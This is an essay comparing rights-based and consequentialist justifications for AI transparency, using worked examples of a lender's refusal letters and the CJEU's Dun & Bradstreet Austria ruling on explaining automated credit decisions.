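# Rights-based and consequentialist grounds for AI transparency, and where they diverge

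## Two reasons for disclosure: it is owed, or it does good

AI transparency is the practice of giving people information about AI systems, such as whether a system is in use, what it is for, how it reached a decision, and how its developer trained and tested it. Sometimes it includes sharing the system itself. Customers, journalists, researchers and governments ask for such information, and developers sometimes volunteer it.

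People ask for disclosure for different reasons. A man who has been refused a loan may think the bank owes him an explanation, whatever he does with it. His demand has a rights-based ground, meaning that a particular person or group has a claim to the information. A researcher may want a company to publish its safety tests only because she expects outside readers to catch mistakes. That is a consequentialist ground, meaning that disclosure is expected to have better results than withholding. Many demands have both grounds, and then there is no need to distinguish them. The difference starts to matter when the information is dangerous, expensive to produce, or of no use to the person asking for it.

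### What can be disclosed, and to whom

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, separates "outward" from "functional" transparency. Outward transparency covers being open about the developer's aims, giving an honest account of what the system can and cannot do, and telling users that they are dealing with a machine. In one of his examples, the airline Aer Lingus had a bot take booking details from customers on Twitter and told them it was a bot only if they asked, a failure that takes little more than honesty to correct.

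Functional transparency concerns a system's inner workings, and Walmsley is much less hopeful about it. Courts in several US states have used COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending from the answers to 137 questions. A prisoner seeking parole can ask why he scored 80 percent, or how the program generally weighs answers about housing against answers about family. An expert might explain his score by pointing to a few extreme answers and still not know how the program works in general. When a system learns its own rules from data, the developer may not know either.

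Current disputes add safety test results, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to Walmsley's list. Disclosing these different items has very different effects. The reason for a refusal lets one person appeal, while the weights let anyone who has them run and alter the model.

The recipients differ as much as the items. At a bank, the loan officer is the user of the system and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, whether or not they use the system. The officer may see a score that the applicant never sees. A regulator can read a document and keep it confidential, which the general public cannot do. So a call for "transparency" is hard to assess until we know what is to be disclosed and to whom.

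Early ethics guidelines rarely settled on either reason for disclosure. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI, nearly nine in ten of them from after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came second with 68, and dignity appeared in 13. The documents varied greatly on what developers should reveal, which could include source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or investments in AI.

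The guidelines also gave different reasons for transparency, though most were consequentialist. According to Jobin and colleagues, the guidelines presented transparency primarily as a way to minimise harm and improve AI. Some gave legal reasons or hoped to foster trust, and a few tied transparency to participation and democracy, where a claim that citizens are entitled to something is most likely to appear. The review cites ten documents for harm and improvement, twelve for trust and six each for law and democracy. Many of these overlap, so they amount to only about two dozen of the 73 documents, and the reasons behind the rest are unknown. The sample also leaned heavily towards rich countries. The United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of it, and no African or South American country appeared in its own right.

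### Claims and the interests behind them

People use "a right to know" loosely. A journalist has a right to look into a bank's software in the sense that she breaks no duty by looking, but the bank also breaks no duty by refusing to talk to her. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called this kind of freedom a privilege and distinguished it from a claim. One person has a claim that another do something exactly when the other owes that person a duty to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of an employee, who has a claim to her wages because her employer owes her a duty to pay them.

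A claim-right to information is a right held by one party that places a duty on another, and breaking that duty wrongs the person who holds the right. An employer who keeps back wages, for example, wrongs the employee, and owes her an apology and compensation on top of the pay. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may do wrong without wronging anybody in particular, since no one charity or beggar was due the money.

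In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) consider a small business owner who demands that a bank judge her application on its merits. Her claim and the bank's duty are the same relation seen from each side. They argue that a bank employee who approves the output of a system she cannot understand has no reasons of her own to share with the applicant, and acts as the system's instrument. On their account, explanations therefore have moral value because staff need them to deal with applicants properly. This is a decent case for explaining the system to the employee, even if no applicant ever asks, but it is less clear that it requires the bank to give the applicant a written explanation.

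The most widely cited explanation of why anyone would have a claim to information comes from the interest theory of rights. Raz (1988) argues in *The Nature of Rights* that a person has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of that person's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. The interest grounds the right, and the right grounds one or more duties. Those duties depend on circumstances, so an old right can create new duties when circumstances change.

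Raz's own example is about disclosure. He argues that in modern states with enormously complex bureaucracies, the old right to take part in politics justifies a duty on the government to publish its plans before it decides and its reasons afterwards, with exceptions for such things as defence secrets. English law contained no such duty when he wrote, but he thought it was a moral duty and a good reason for Parliament or the courts to create a legal one. Someone could argue in the same way that the spread of automated decisions gives people a claim to explanations, based on an interest they had long before computers.

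This route has two limits that bear on AI. First, Raz allows an interest to ground a right only where the duty would make a significant difference to that interest, so nobody has a right to information that could not help people in their position. Second, the interest that justifies a right may not belong to the person who holds it. Raz notes that journalists have a right to protect their sources mainly because the public benefits from a press that can gather information. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that the journalist's own interest is then not sufficient to ground the right, though Raz's definition requires it to be. A researcher who claims a right to inspect a company's model is in much the same position. The inspection matters because of the good it does for everyone else, so it seems strained to say that access is owed to the researcher.

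The main rival to the interest theory is the will theory, on which a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". The holder can waive the duty, as when someone releases you from a promise you made to them. Will theorists have trouble explaining rights that nobody can give up, such as the right not to be enslaved, and the rights of infants, who cannot exercise such control. Interest theorists can accept both. In Raz's account, a child's right to education places duties on others whether or not the child wants schooling.

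### How much a right can withstand

Few philosophers think that rights always override other considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers Alan Gewirth's right not to be the victim of a homicidal project as a candidate for an absolute right, but adds that not everyone would accept even that one if infringing it were the only way to save a great many lives. Thomas Nagel, who defends strong rights, concedes that some evils are great enough to justify killing an innocent person to prevent them. If a right against murder gives way above some threshold of harm, a right to a letter from a bank surely does too. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) describes a common view of rights as weighty considerations that often, but not always, settle a moral debate.

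Even a weak right can rule out some reasons entirely. Suppose you promised to check on a friend's houseplants. The promise is trivial, and a family emergency would excuse you from keeping it, but the excuse that you can't be bothered carries no weight at all. Similarly, if people had a right to an explanation from a lender, the lender could not refuse because its staff find explanation letters tedious, though it could still argue that the letters help thieves.

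Philosophers disagree about what remains when a right is overridden. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that an overridden right can still create obligations. A starving man who takes your pie may do no wrong, yet he should apologise and pay you back when he can. Scanlon (2009), in *Rights and Interests*, rejects the idea of balancing rights against each other. He argues that interests conflict and need balancing, while rights must be defined so that they do not conflict. A right to an explanation would then include its exceptions, such as fraud, and a lender that relied on one would not be overriding the right.

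### The consequentialist test

A consequentialist needs none of this apparatus to decide whether to disclose. Let *p* be the probability that someone puts the information to good use and *B* the benefit if they do. Let *q* be the probability that someone misuses it and *H* the harm. Then disclose if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *H*

Each quantity is measured relative to withholding the information. If a fraudster has a 30 percent chance of working out a lender's rules by sending in trial applications, and a 32 percent chance if he is given them, then *q* is 2 percentage points. The harm a disclosure adds beyond what people could already do is its marginal risk. Benefits are likewise smaller when the recipient could have learned the same thing elsewhere. Where there are many recipients or outcomes, each side becomes a sum, and the cost of preparing the information is added to the right side. These numbers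 are all hard to estimate, which gives a forecaster who wants a particular answer a lot of room to choose estimates that support it.

A threshold right adds one more term, *T*. It requires disclosure unless the right-hand side exceeds the left by more than *T*. If *T* is zero, this is the consequentialist test again, and if *T* is infinite, it is an absolute right. The formula is a little too simple, because it doesn't capture how a right excludes some considerations from the sum altogether, and no one has a figure for *T*. But it shows what the two sides would be arguing about in a given case.

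Consequentialists also differ over what to test. Some ask whether a particular disclosure to a particular person will do more good than harm, while others ask which general rule of disclosure would have the best results if everyone followed it. Rule consequentialists can sincerely talk about rights, which they regard as the rules whose general observance leads to the best distribution of advantages. A statutory right to disclosure may therefore exist because disclosure is owed or because it does good, and the reason is not always clear from the statute's text.

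### Four questions, and a lender whose letters nobody reads

People often call a demand for information a "right" whatever its ground, so their wording is a poor guide to what the ground is. It is more useful to vary the circumstances and see whether the demand still holds. The table shows what to expect.

| Question | Rights-based ground | Consequentialist ground |
|---|---|---|
| Does the demand lapse if the recipient will not use the information? | No, so long as people in that position have an interest in having it | Yes, unless disclosure does good by some other route |
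| Would a better-placed recipient do instead? | No, just as paying a stranger does not settle a debt | Yes, and would be preferable |
| Can gains to others outweigh it? | Only above a threshold | Yes, any net gain will do |
| Can the recipient waive it? | Usually | A waiver has no force of its own; it is evidence that the recipient expects little benefit |

A hypothetical lender screens applications with a model and refuses 10,000 people a year. It sends each of them a letter giving the main reasons, and 2 percent read it. Of those 200 readers, 20 find a mistake in their records, and each is $1,000 better off after the lender corrects it, for a total benefit of $20,000. The letters cost $3 each, or $30,000 in total. There is also a 5 percent chance that they help a gang steal $200,000 it could not otherwise have stolen, an expected loss of $10,000. The total expected cost of $40,000 exceeds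 the $20,000 benefit, so the letters fail the consequentialist test.

A consequentialist might also consider other policies. If the lender wrote only to people who asked, and the same 200 asked, the letters would cost $600 and the risk of theft would stay the same, so the total cost would be $10,600 and the policy would pass. The lender might do better still by spending $50,000 on an independent auditor. If the auditor discovered that the model misreads the accounts of self-employed people, and so spared 300 of them a wrongful refusal, the benefit would be $300,000, and the lender would not need to send any letters.

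Now suppose the applicants have a claim to the letters. Raz attaches rights to people's general characteristics and accepts that a right may do a particular holder no good, as when someone owns property that is more trouble than it is worth. A person who throws the letter away is still a refused applicant, and so still has a right to it, even though the 9,800 unread letters count as waste in the calculation above. The 2 percent figure might matter in another way. If people ignore the letters because they contain only a phrase like "insufficient score", the letters make no significant difference to anyone's interests. On Raz's account nobody then has a right to letters like these, and the remedy is to write better ones.

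Disclosure to an auditor ought not to satisfy a duty owed to applicants, but that depends on the interest behind their claim. If their interest is in an accurate decision, an audit protects it far better than a letter most of them will not open, and the duty to write to them may lapse. If their interest is in being able to dispute their own case, an audit cannot replace an explanation. As a third possibility, Walmsley suggests letting people contest decisions that have not been explained to them, since they can challenge a result as wrong or unfair without knowing how the system produced it. That would help an applicant with an obvious error on file. It would help much less with discrimination because, as he points out, someone can usually defend a single biased decision with a plausible argument.

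Believers in a right to an explanation would not let a net saving of $20,000, or $2 per applicant, outweigh it. They might well let the lender drop the letters if sending them would allow a gang to empty thousands of customers' accounts, but they would disagree about whether the lender then had anything to make up for. A follower of Thomson would expect it to make amends to the applicants, perhaps with an apology and a second look at their applications by a member of staff. Someone who had written the exception into the right from the start would think no amends were due.

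If people can waive their claim to an explanation, an applicant who ticks a box saying "no letter, please" releases the lender from its duty to write. Both grounds then favour writing only to applicants who want a letter, but they still differ on how the lender should handle the choice. A lender that owes explanations must make sure applicants know they can ask for one, and cannot make ticking the box a condition of applying, whereas a lender that weighs only results will do these things only if they lead to better results. If most applicants ticked the box and the lender grew careless because it had few letters to write, a consequentialist would have reason to abolish the box and send letters even to people who do not want them.

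That last possibility shows that the questions are weakest at separating rights from *rules* with good results. Suppose that having to state its reasons 10,000 times a year leads the lender to choose a model whose reasons it can state, and that this prevents 100 wrongful refusals. The rule now produces another $100,000 of benefit, most of it for people who never open their letters. The demand for disclosure still holds when a particular applicant ignores the letter, so from outside it looks just like a claim. One way to tell the two apart is to propose an exception that lets the lender skip anyone who has never opened a letter from it, supposing that it still chooses its models just as carefully. The good results remain, so the rule consequentialist seems bound to accept the exception, while an applicant with a claim has no reason to. This illustrates an old complaint about rights based on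 results, which is that the theorist has to limit them whenever doing so would produce better results.

### Agreement, and rights that point the other way

The interest theory mostly explains why the two grounds agree as often as they do, despite their differences. If rights protect important interests, then respecting a right usually does somebody some good, and a consequentialist counts that good too. For example, a refused applicant who finds an error, appeals and gets her loan has received what the lender owed her and has also gained a benefit of $1,000. The agreement is weaker for those who ground rights in a person's standing rather than in interests. Warren Quinn held that people have rights because it is fitting to recognise them as independent beings, and that respect for rights is good because people have those rights, not the reverse. Someone who thinks this way about explanations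 could insist on one even if it did the applicant no good.

Rights, as well as consequences, can count against disclosure, because other people may have a claim to keep information private. Suppose our lender refused a woman partly because two people at her previous address had stopped paying their debts. A full explanation would reveal their affairs to her. They have a claim against that, and her claim to reasons does not obviously outweigh it. Doctors, lawyers and priests hold information under similar duties of confidence. Privacy appeared in 47 of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, as a value in some and a right in others.

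Companies assert rights of their own. The owner of COMPAS treated its calculations as trade secrets and did not release them for audit. Raz accepts that corporations can hold rights, but he thinks their interests matter only insofar as serving them benefits people. If he is right, protecting a trade secret is a much weaker reason to withhold information from a prisoner whose liberty is at stake than protecting another prisoner's medical history would be.

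A consequentialist may also defend secrecy, most obviously when spreading true information risks harm (an information hazard). But the same reasoning can favor disclosure over someone's right to privacy. If our lender published every borrower's full file, researchers might find biases in its model that no auditor had thought to look for, and the benefits could outweigh the borrowers' embarrassment. On the consequentialist test alone, the lender should then publish. The borrowers could fairly object that they had not consented.

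## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, was in much the same position as the hypothetical lender's refused applicants. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's ability to pay, found her a poor risk. Her case reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what companies have to explain about such decisions.

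CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to say no more. It had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her carried equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to explain the score, or at least by failing to say properly why it couldn't. The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. The council said the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

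CK then sued to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the personal data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought it should also disclose a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the other information. The judges had particular reason to want a check because the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. They reasoned that the right to receive information would be useless if a company could satisfy the law with incorrect information. They asked the CJEU how much CK could demand.

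### What the company must explain

The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce. It held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data in reaching the result. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and lawyers had long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, one of the introductory passages that help judges interpret the law.

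The Court read the right to information as a right to whatever explanation a person needs to challenge an automated decision. It reasoned that Article 22 lets people express their point of view on such a decision and contest it, and that they can't do either effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. Raz derives new duties from old rights in a similar way. On this reading, the company owes CK the explanation, and she did not have to show that a better one would have got her the phone contract.

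The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so giving CK the formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. A company still has this duty if its system is complicated. The Court suggested that a company might tell an applicant how far a change in her data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the profile used for the refusal differed from the one the company had described, the company also had to explain how it had arrived at the one it used.

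An explanation of this kind tells people what to change, but it may leave out what they most need to know to object. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that she would have been approved if she had a long loan history. She can now try to build one, but she still doesn't know whether the lender values a loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing or because well-off people tend to have one. The second reason would give her much stronger grounds for complaint.

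### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot settle the matter in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the rights and interests involved and decides how much the applicant may see, but it should not withhold everything.

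CK wanted to understand the decision and to be sure that the company's account of it was true. Under this arrangement, a judge can check that account for her by reading the formula and a list of strangers' scores that she never sees. She still needs an explanation, because the judge cannot understand the decision on her behalf.

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) discusses an American case in which the court put more weight on people's ability to check a result. Teachers had challenged a scoring system that ranked them. The court found that they could not exercise their constitutional right to due process without access to the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, because they needed to reproduce their scores and look for errors. Most teachers could do little with source code by themselves, which is roughly the CJEU's objection to handing over formulas.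 But a statistician working for all of them could find a mistake that a plain-language letter would not reveal.

The Court told judges weighing CK's claim against a trade secret to balance her rights against the rights of others, and to look for a way of informing her that infringes neither. Judges who do this are not necessarily applying the consequentialist test. The Court did not ask whether the benefits of the explanation would outweigh its burdens, and with a contract worth €120 a year at stake, they might well not have.

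### The GDPR and the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person express her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. CK relied on a further right, the right to information in Article 15.

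Her claim could have failed because of the word "solely" in Article 22. Dun & Bradstreet might have argued that it only produced a score and that the phone operator made the decision, while the operator might have replied that it knew nothing about how the score worked. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), another case about credit scores, the CJEU closed most of this gap by holding that a score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it draws strongly on it. Article 22 still does not cover a lender whose staff decide for themselves.

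Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those decisions. It applies to uses the Act classes as high-risk, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to AI systems. If Dun & Bradstreet really did just give a few facts equal weight, its method might not count as AI, whereas the GDPR covers automated decisions whatever the technique.

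Under the original Act, Article 86 would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed changing the GDPR to clarify that a company may automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it. Another proposed change would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The applicant's motive would then matter more than it does in an ordinary claim, since a creditor does not have to say what she wants the money for.

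### Informed self-advocacy

A legal right to an explanation doesn't show that anyone was owed one before the law was passed. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people are owed explanations even without such a law. In one of its examples, Washington, D.C., introduced a model for evaluating teachers in 2009 and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone who could tell them why they had lost their jobs.

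Her argument uses a version of the interest theory of rights, taken from Scanlon, in which rights limit what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

The interest is in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of abilities that let people speak up for themselves and get things done within an institution. The first is representation, putting your interests and values to the people who make the rules. The second is agency, knowing the rules well enough to plan around them, as when someone spends two years building a credit record. The third is accountability, getting mistakes and unfair treatment corrected afterwards. These abilities depend on each other, because there's little point in building a credit record if you cannot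 correct an error that wipes it out.

She limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, either because these institutions can coerce them or because they distribute goods people can hardly do without. It's unfair to punish people under rules they had no chance to follow, and she thinks something similar holds for credit and jobs. CK could easily avoid a single phone company but not a credit agency, since another operator could use the same score.

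Opacity threatens self-advocacy. People need to be able to advocate for themselves in large institutions because those institutions are powerful and complex, but power and complexity also make institutions hard to understand. Algorithms worsen this problem, though it is older than they are. Vredenburgh takes her opening example from Kafka's *The Trial*, which involves no computer and whose hero never learns what he is accused of.

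To argue that explanations are necessary, she has to show that they work better than other kinds of information. She considers Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal agency that enforces employment law. Behm never received an explanation, so his case might suggest that people need only evidence of unfairness.

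Vredenburgh replies that most applicants in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. A woman who knows that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful measure of trustworthiness. She needs to hear the employer's reason for using the score before she can see what is wrong with it. This is a good argument for telling people reasons as well as facts, but the Behm case seems to show at least as clearly that people need a lawyer.

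Her account of what people are owed partly accepts this. Simple explanations may be too inaccurate to use, accurate ones may be too complicated to understand, and writing one for each person would cost too much. She concludes that decision-makers owe people a general description of the rules and the main reasons for having and applying them. They also owe people information about what causes good outcomes across the population, such as which habits make borrowers more likely to repay. People who act on that information become better borrowers, while those who know only the scoring rule may just learn to look like better ones. Finally, people should have free access to experts who can interpret all this and argue on their behalf, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

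Knowing the general rules a system follows can be enough to correct its mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers, who earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others, received demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without being told how the system had processed their own file.

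Explanations of general rules would not have been enough for CK. She had already been told one such rule, "We give these data equal weight", but the profile that led to the refusal did not match what the company had told her. The CJEU gave her an explanation of what happened to her own data, which is more than Vredenburgh thinks people are normally owed. Vredenburgh does allow for more personal explanations where credit matters more to people's lives, and a free expert could have spotted the mismatch and pressed the company about it. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, Vredenburgh would also rule out systems so opaque that nobody affected can learn how to comply with their rules.

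### Weighing costs one person at a time

Vredenburgh's condition that the right exists only if explanations impose a tolerable burden resembles the consequentialist test, but she weighs burdens differently. A burden is tolerable if the arrangement can be justified to each person, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it. This is Scanlon's contractualism, which compares the strongest complaint any one person has against an arrangement with the strongest complaint any one person would have without it, and does not add up many people's small complaints into a large one.

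Suppose a phone operator spends €1 million a year explaining its refusals, and recovers the money by charging two million customers 50 cents each. The explanations help 5,000 refused applicants, who gain €100 each on average. Their total gain is €500,000, which is half the cost, so the explanations fail the consequentialist test. A contractualist compares the strongest individual complaint on each side. If the operator explains, a customer can complain of losing 50 cents. If it doesn't, the strongest complaint comes from an applicant whom every operator turns away because of an error she cannot discover. Her complaint is much stronger, so for the contractualist the operator must explain. That would still be true if the cost were €5 million and ten million customers shared it, because each would still pay only 50 cents.

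The method can also work against disclosure. If a full explanation to CK would reveal a neighbour's new address to a violent former husband, the neighbour's complaint could be enough to justify withholding it, even if such explanations did a lot of good overall.

A contractualist complaint needn't be about welfare either. CK could object that a company had power over her without having to answer to her, even if a perfectly accurate system would also have refused her. A consequentialist can count her frustration as a harm only if she finds out about the score and feels frustrated, but her objection holds even if she never finds out.

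Counting complaints one person at a time less clearly supports the limits Vredenburgh sets. She rejects fully personal explanations because decision-makers would bear the burden of collecting data about each individual and documenting every decision in detail. But a company's burden eventually falls on its customers, staff and shareholders, and if it is spread thinly enough, none of them has much of a complaint. This way of counting might then require explanations that are more personal than she wants. She would do better to point to identifiable people who would lose a lot. She mentions that accurate but complex algorithms can help distribute benefits fairly, and someone who got a loan only because of such an algorithm would have a serious complaint if the lender had to stop using it.

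Her evidence that general explanations are affordable is that many laws already require something similar. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, for example, and British guidance tells employers to keep records of why they disciplined someone. These examples show that businesses can operate under such duties, but not that they can produce accurate explanations cheaply for every kind of model, which is the point her critics dispute most strongly.

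### Trust and consideration as grounds

Other philosophers base a duty to explain on the relationship between the parties, rather than on what the applicant will do with the answer. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge start with informed consent, which they see as an assurance of trust in a transaction that is still incomplete when the customer agrees. On this view, the reasons for asking for consent already entail a right to an explanation afterwards. People often say that informed consent is dead, because companies reuse personal data in ways that nobody could have described when they collected it. Kim and Routledge think this claim treats consent as a transaction that is complete once the customer has agreed.

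Their argument fits a customer who gives a phone company her details and later finds that it has used them to predict whether she will pay her bills. Nobody could have told her everything at the start, so the company should tell her when it matters. She has this claim even if she doesn't intend to appeal. The argument is harder to apply to a credit agency, which may obtain most of its data from other businesses. CK was trying to deal with the phone operator, and it isn't obvious that she ever trusted Dun & Bradstreet with anything. A defender could say that the operator takes on the duty when it passes her details along, and must buy scores only from agencies that will explain them.

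Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties concern both what decision-makers find out and how they act on it. An organisation that relies on an opaque system may breach them because it cannot tell whether it has taken the right things into account. Brand and Nannini's bank employee, who approves outputs she doesn't understand, has a similar problem. If this is what is wrong with using opaque systems, a letter to the applicant comes too late to prevent it. On this view, the applicant was owed a proper decision, and an explanation is mainly evidence that she got one. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the duty is owed instead to the political community in whose name power is exercised.

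### Objections to the right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get the goods people want from it.

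People don't need an explanation if they can get the same protection without one. If the phone operator had to have an employee review any refusal on request, CK could have asked for a review, and the employee might have noticed that someone with very good credit had been turned down. She would then have got her contract without learning anything about the score. That seems enough for someone who only wants a phone. But it wouldn't help her with the next business that bought the same score, and she would have to trust that the employee had really looked.

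The impossibility objection is strongest against complex machine-learning systems. Taylor argues that a useful explanation must identify factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. She doubts that such explanations are reliably available for complex systems, but treats this as an open empirical question. People often also want to know why those factors counted, and she finds it strange to ask a machine for reasons, as it would be to ask a cloud why it rained on you. Engineers can build a simpler model that imitates the complex one and explain that instead. But *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, from Tech Policy Press, points out that such explanations are only approximations, and get less reliable as the model becomes more complex. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, also find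 a persistent gap between what a meaningful legal right would require and what machine learning can deliver.

None of this would have excused Dun & Bradstreet. The court's expert could say what a full account of CK's score would contain, down to the intervals for each factor, so the company could have explained its method but kept it secret. When a company really can't explain a decision, it's usually because it chose a system that can't be explained, and an inability it brought on itself doesn't excuse it. If lenders owe applicants an explanation, they owe it before they choose a model, which gives them a reason to choose one they can explain. How much accuracy they would lose is a separate question, and it matters more in medicine than for phone contracts.

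Karlan and Kugelberg also object to treating automated decisions as special. They argue that supporters of the right demand more justification for these decisions than for similar parts of science policy, without good reason. A health agency, for instance, might set a vaccination schedule using statistical models that few citizens could follow. This criticism applies to anyone who thinks algorithms are uniquely objectionable. Vredenburgh can largely escape it, since her argument covers any institution that people can't avoid, and she cites the American practice of publishing the reasons for a proposed regulation so that the public can comment. But this makes her claim much larger. Taylor observes that taking the case for explanations seriously would mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers, with upheaval in industries from banking to medicine.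 Taylor doesn't think this refutes the right, but it does mean that the case for it has to be very strong.

Finally, Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. This is a fair challenge to interest theorists, who need an interest that many people share. But it is hard to know how rare these cases are, because errors that only an explanation would reveal go uncounted when no explanation is given. A regulator could find out by investigating a random sample of refusals in depth and counting the mistakes that other checks had missed. The objection would look strong if there were two such mistakes in 10,000 refusals, but not if there were 200.

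### An audit of the scores or an answer for CK

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, as a better way to get what people want from explanations. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, without discovering why it does so. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think and feel.

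Taylor cites New York City's law on automated hiring tools as a partly outcome-based approach. The law requires employers to publish audits comparing how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. Suppose a personality test passes 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, well below the 80 percent that American regulators use as a rough sign of discrimination. If the employer then drops the test, thousands of women may benefit without having to read a letter or file a complaint. But an applicant like Kyle Behm, who suspects that he failed because of bipolar disorder, won't find an answer in the audit, because the law doesn't require a comparison by disability. Even if it did, he couldn't learn from a group figure why he scored "red".

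The same thing could easily happen with credit scores. Suppose an auditor examines 100,000 of an agency's assessments and finds that the agency gives lower scores to people who have recently moved house, although they pay their bills as reliably as everyone else. The agency corrects the rule, and 3,000 people who would have been refused get phone contracts. CK has not moved for years. In this version, her score is low because the agency attached a stranger's unpaid bill to her file. To the auditor she is one error in 100,000, which is within the normal range, and after the audit she still has no contract and still doesn't know why. If the agency had told her that her score was low because of an unpaid bill from 2021, she would have known at once that the bill wasn't hers.

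Individual explanations would not have revealed what the auditor found. Each person who had moved would have read that a recent change of address counted against them. That explanation is true and sounds reasonable, and none of them could have known that other movers were paying their bills. If explaining every refusal would have uncovered 40 mix-ups like CK's, the explanations would have helped 40 people, while the audit would have helped 3,000. A consequentialist who could fund only the explanations or the audit should fund the audit.

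A contractualist might agree. People whom the agency wrongly marked down for moving have complaints as serious as CK's, and Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally serious complaints. But this settles only what the agency should do first. CK would have to wait, and the agency would still owe her an explanation, because treating other people better does not satisfy her claim to one. A consequentialist, by contrast, would say that after the audit the next €30,000 should go wherever it does the most good, which may be another audit.

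In practice, both are often possible. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation gives people the illusion of a remedy but little real help. Privacy law has often placed unreasonable burdens on ordinary individuals. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Vredenburgh's free experts could do some of the same work. If 500 people who had moved house took their letters to the same adviser, the adviser would see a pattern that none of them could see alone. An auditor with access to all the scores would find it sooner, but the adviser would also have CK's letter about the unpaid bill.

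The outcome-based approach is weakest when secrecy is the only obstacle to an explanation. Taylor accepts that if a company disclosed how it makes decisions, it would be reasonable to ask for its reasons again, and Dun & Bradstreet could have disclosed this. Taylor also admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own affairs, which is a large part of what CK wanted.

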